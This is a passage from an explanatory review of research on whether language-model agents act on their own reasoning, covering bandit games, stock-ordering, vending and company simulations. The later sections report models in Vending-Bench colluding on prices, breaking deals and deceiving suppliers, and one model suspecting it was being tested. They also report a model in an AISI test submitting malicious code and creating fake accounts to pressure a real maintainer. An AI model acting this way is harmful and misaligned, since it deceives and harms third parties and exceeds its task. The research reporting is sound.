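$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is its average reward so far and $n_i$ is how often the player has pressed it. Suppose that green has averaged 0.60 over 16 presses and red has averaged 0.45 over 4. Their scores are 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the rule presses red even though green has paid better. An untried button has an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

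The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write down the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games, 87% of its written calculations identified the right button. But after a correct calculation, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64%.)

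The greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some button is still untried, so every one of these mistakes was a failure to try a new button. In one example, the model had pressed only blue and green. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores, but then pressed green again because green's score was high enough to justify another try.

Much of the knowledge in this test was therefore easy to state, because while untried buttons remained, the model mainly had to write that it should try them first. It still failed to follow a rule it had just written down. When a program made it try every button once at the start, it nearly matched UCB.

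Departing from UCB can be a good decision, though. With 20 buttons, the two larger Gemma models did better than UCB over 50 presses, because UCB spends its first 20 presses trying each button once.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding them for what their presses earned, and both improved. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for each new button raised that share further, from about 50% to 70%. But the researchers didn't repeat the comparison between calculations and presses after this training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the models following their own reasoning more closely.

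### Near-optimal choices on classic tests

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published two months later, reached a much more favorable conclusion. The researchers gave three psychology tests to five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, and to 360 people, mostly students.

The Iowa Gambling Task is also a bandit task. Players draw 80 cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money over time because of large penalties. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and four came close to UCB. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players work out a hidden matching rule that changes without warning. Four of the models beat people and the fifth matched them.

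These tasks require much less exploration than the button tasks. Trying all four decks once takes 5% of the draws, while trying ten buttons takes 20% of the presses and trying 20 takes 40%. Half of the decks are good, so a player who settles early has a fair chance of picking a good one. The card-sorting task has only three possible rules, and a wrong match immediately counts against one of them. The models were also stronger than Gemma. The study shows that they chose well on easier problems, but it didn't compare what they wrote with what they chose, so it doesn't contradict a gap between the two.

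In the third test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, "near-optimal" means close to the highest expected score, which is a debatable standard. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet part of their score on the color of that box. Betting the maximum of 95% on the more common color gives the highest expected score. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds and got the highest scores. People bet less when the odds were worse.

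Suppose a player with a score of 100 always bets 95% over eight rounds, which use each split from 9–1 to 6–4 twice. The expected score at the end is about 2,060. But the average number of wins is six, and six wins and two losses leave the player with

$$100 \times 1.95^6 \times 0.05^2 \approx 14.$$

The high average comes from a few very lucky runs. A company that managed its cash this way would probably go bankrupt, so the people who varied their bets may have had the better policy for most situations outside the game.

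### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, July 2026) uses a longer series of decisions to test whether models act on what they have worked out. An agent orders stock for a company that imports electronics. The company starts with 80 units and sells roughly 20 a week, and the agent tries to keep total costs low for 26 weeks.

Sea freight through the Suez Canal has a base price of 4 dollars a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs 15 dollars and arrives the next week. A missed sale costs 20 dollars, and each unit in storage or in transit costs 1 dollar a week. The agent can also lock in freight rates, inspect a delivery for defects, or pay for information. It must write down its reasons with every order.

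Six hidden factors affect the costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the canal. Each can go wrong for a while and then recover. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Most of these are noisy, and the supplier's scorecard always looks one level better than the truth. The simulation fixes the hidden events in advance, so every agent faces the same problems, and an agent's orders affect only how much those problems cost.

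An agent may lose money because it misread the symptoms, or because it read them correctly but placed bad orders. Comparing it with a reference policy that has access to the hidden factors doesn't separate these two failures. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference policy that has access only to the information the agent has. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state, generates about 200 possible futures, tries a small set of actions in each, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

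For example, the number of ships passing through the canal falls in the same way in the first week of a real closure and in a false alarm. When trouble is building up, the chance of a closure in any week is 50% and the chance of a false alarm is 20%. After a fall, the probability of a real closure is therefore

$$\frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.20} \approx 71\%.$$

The comparison is still not completely fair, as Deb and Krishnan acknowledge, because the reference policy uses the odds of 50% and 20%, while the agent gets only a description in words. Some of an agent's shortfall may come from not having these odds.

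At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores every symptom. Each week, it orders enough to bring the total in storage and in transit up to about 93 units. An agent's skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{ref}}},$$

where each $C$ is a total cost. In one episode, the rule cost 9,101 dollars, the reference policy 6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 8,539. Sonnet's skill was 562 divided by 2,169, or 0.26.

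Each of four models played 50 episodes. The table shows the share of hidden problems that each model named in its reasons, and how long the model took to name them.

| Model | Problems named | Average delay | Average skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
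| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed problems almost equally well, but their costs differed greatly. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a rule with no problem detection, even though they named problems slightly faster than the other two models. DeepSeek's average is a little misleading, because the model beat the rule in more than half of its episodes, but a few very expensive ones pulled its average score below zero.

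### Too little and too much

In the episode where Sonnet had a skill of 0.26, it responded too little. In week 16 it identified that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. The congestion lasted until week 24, while demand rose. By week 22, Sonnet had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing, treating the 104 units in transit as ample. Those units were delayed by the congestion it had already identified. Sonnet went four weeks in a row without stock, and each week cost 660 to 823 dollars.

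A sea order placed in week 22 couldn't have arrived before week 25, so earlier decisions also contributed to the shortage. By then, air freight was the only quick way to restock, and at 15 dollars a unit it was still cheaper than a missed sale.

DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more when 117 were already in transit. Together, these covered about ten weeks of normal demand. After the canal reopened, the company still had to pay for the emergency measures and the surplus stock. DeepSeek's skill in that episode was −1.45.

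The same model can make both mistakes. In all nine episodes where Sonnet did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the gap between their results. About nine in ten of those air orders came during an actual disruption, so Sonnet was overpaying to solve real problems. The evidence that Grok and DeepSeek overspent comes from reading examples and from their high costs despite relatively few shortages. Deb and Krishnan didn't break those costs down.

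Models named a real problem but still ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of weeks, and in up to 43% in episodes with long-lasting congestion. These figures don't directly measure the gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it. Every model ran out more often in weeks when it named a problem than in weeks when it missed one, because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout.

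Naming a problem is also different from knowing what to do about it. In 63% of the episodes with serious quality problems, GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection, although it mentioned the problems in its reasons. Deb and Krishnan count this as responding too little, but the simulation's prices suggest that the model was often right not to inspect. At the worst quality level, 6% of units are defective, so a delivery of 20 contains 1.2 on average. An inspection costs 40 dollars and recovers about 70% of the defective units, or 0.84 of a unit. Each recovered unit saves 15 dollars in repairs and at most 20 for a missed sale. The inspection therefore saves at most about 29 dollars, and it can't pay for itself unless the delivery has at least 28 units.

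Gemma wrote down the correct action and then took a different one. Some of the nine models in the cancer study similarly wrote down the correct next step and then didn't choose it. The models in STOCKTAKE had written down only the correct diagnosis and still had to weigh the costs of responding to it, so some of their losses may come from weighing those costs badly rather than failing to act on a conclusion. Whatever the cause, an accurate diagnosis poorly predicted whether the agent would save money.

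### Beliefs inside the network

*STOCKTAKE* relies on what models write. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) also examines their activations. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games in which both players choose A or B at the same time. The opponent followed a fixed random strategy that the model had to infer from earlier rounds. The researchers trained probes to read an estimate of that strategy from the activations, and they call this estimate the model's internal belief.

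Suppose the model earns 3 points for playing A if the opponent plays A and 9 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns it 6 and 5 points respectively. If the probe's estimate of the model's internal belief is that the opponent plays A 70% of the time, the expected score is 4.8 points for A and 5.7 for B, so B is the best action given that belief.

Sobotka and colleagues found that in about 95% of games, Llama would have earned more if it had chosen the best response to its internal belief about its opponent. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and knowing the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama's actual play scored about 34. The best response to its belief would have scored about 97.

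The 95% figure overstates the gap because it mainly counts how often a model could have gained anything, however small. A model that gives the worse action even a 5% chance counts as having room to improve. Some of the errors also can't be failures to use a belief about the opponent, because in about half of all such games with random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does. The main prompt also told models to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't compare expected payoffs in writing.

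Even so, Llama's low score shows that a network can contain the information for a good decision and fail to use it. When the researchers altered the activations to change the model's belief about the opponent, its choices moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Stating the belief in the prompt affected the choices more, but didn't consistently raise the payoffs.

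### A year of running a vending machine

The stock-ordering test scores an agent against what it could have known, but the best-known business simulation, Vending-Bench 2 from the company Andon Labs, reports only how much money the agent has at the end. The agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail, and customers may demand refunds, according to the research organization Epoch AI.

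GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than the older Opus 5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result, but this figure is not an average of human players' results.

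An agent's final balance doesn't show why it did badly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on the benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Fable realized it was in a test and remembered details from the paper about the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Fable was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. Its low score may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a business it believed to be real.

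The balance also leaves out harm to others. In one version, several agents run competing machines and can email each other. Reece (2026) describes a game in which every agent paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to charge at least $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14. This cut its profit on each bottle from 65 to 64 cents. If it would otherwise have sold 100 bottles, two more sales would have been enough to raise its total profit.

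Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi. Sol had predicted its competitors' reactions well enough to profit from them, so poor short-term foresight doesn't explain its broken agreements. But outside the simulation, agreeing on prices with competitors is usually illegal, and a company that breaks its agreements may lose the trust it needs to make new ones. The score reflects these consequences only if they reduce the balance before the year ends.

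The three newer models in the September test didn't agree on prices, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An owner who chose an agent by its final balance would have picked GPT-6 Sol over the other two without learning about the deception.

Andon Labs has also begun testing agents with real money. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists online businesses that models invented and ran. One of them sold funeral programs, made two sales and lost 503 dollars. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with 1,000 dollars apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra ranked first with an average loss of 89 dollars. It spent little on advertising and made no sales.

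Doing nothing would have lost no money and beaten all 15. But 77 hours is very short for a new business, and a good founder might also be losing money at that point, so the ranking mostly shows which ones spent least.

### Five hundred days in charge of a company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested agents on many decisions that affect one another. The agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, adds server capacity and negotiates with business customers, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It has to infer the preferences of 26 customer groups from sales, complaints and cancellations. Better products eventually lead competitors to catch up, and a drop in quality for one group can damage the company's reputation with others.

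Each of 16 models had three attempts. Only three finished their best attempt with more than they started with.

| Player | Final cash, best attempt | Attempts ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

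Reporting only the best attempt makes the models look better than they usually were. Sol's average over three attempts was only about 3.8 million if a bankrupt company counts as worth nothing. The simple rule, which fixes prices, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to recent use, also had an advantage. The researchers tried many settings for it and reported the best version, while the models had to find good settings as they ran the company. The comparison therefore shows that a simple policy could have done better, but not that a manager new to the simulation would have found it.

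Chen and colleagues also asked five of the models to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors during the first weeks than three models that did badly overall. Unlike in *STOCKTAKE*, the agents that better understood what would happen also made better decisions. One reason may be that the models here differed much more in ability. Forecast accuracy also partly reflects control over spending, since an agent that sticks to its spending plan can predict its cash more easily.

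The software around a model also affected its decisions. Fable 5 and Sol did worse when run through their developers' own programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, than through a minimal interface. With the programming agents, they took far fewer steps per simulated day, possibly because the instructions in those products are written for programming. A poor result can therefore reflect the agent's software as well as the model's judgment.

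### An attack the model called harmful

The UK AI Security Institute found a more serious difference between judgment and action. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

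In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that when it replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. But when researchers asked the model separately whether attacking would be harmful, it often answered yes.

Ignorance of the likely harm is therefore a poor explanation for many of the attacks. There are several others. The model may have given too much weight to completing its task, or may not have believed that the person was real. It may also never have considered the question while it was working, because a judgment that a model gives when someone asks for it doesn't necessarily come up when nobody does. Anyone who wants to know whether an agent will avoid an action has to put it in a position to take that action. (Newer Claude models attacked less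 often in the same scenario, but also more often said that they were being tested.)

### Closing the gap

If a model makes good estimates but chooses badly, a program can make the final choice instead. Ollie Liu and colleagues take this approach in *DeLLMa* (2024). A language model lists the things that could affect the result, estimates their probabilities, and compares pairs of possible outcomes. A program then turns these comparisons into utilities and picks the option with the highest expected utility. In the supplier example, the model would estimate the chances of failure and judge how bad each outcome would be, and the program would choose A or B.

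The method raised accuracy by up to 40% over competing approaches on problems about which crops to plant and which stocks to buy. An answer counted as correct if it picked the option that turned out best, so luck affected every method's scores.

In 2025, Xiusi Chen and colleagues introduced DecisionFlow, which has the model extract the possible actions, their attributes and any constraints from a description, then build a formula for comparing the actions. It improved accuracy by up to 30% over strong prompts. A user can also inspect the formula and correct a weight.

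Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that handing the final step to a program could bring a large gain, at least in their simple games. But the program uses the language model's estimates even when they are wrong, and it chooses only among the options the model lists.

Training can instead improve the agent's own choices. Kai Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, had models try various actions and trained them to predict the result of each. They then trained the models to imitate experts. In a simulated online shop, a small Llama model succeeded about 60% of the time after both stages, compared with about 42% after imitation alone. On simulated household tasks, where imitation already worked well, the gain was only about five percentage points.

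Training an agent to predict the effects of actions helps because experts' records contain few bad actions. The taxi network failed after a wrong turn for the same reason. An agent trained on the results of bad actions can learn to avoid them and gets some practice at recovering. The method requires a setting where trying a bad action does little harm, so it suits a simulated shop but not the handling of a company's only supplier contract.
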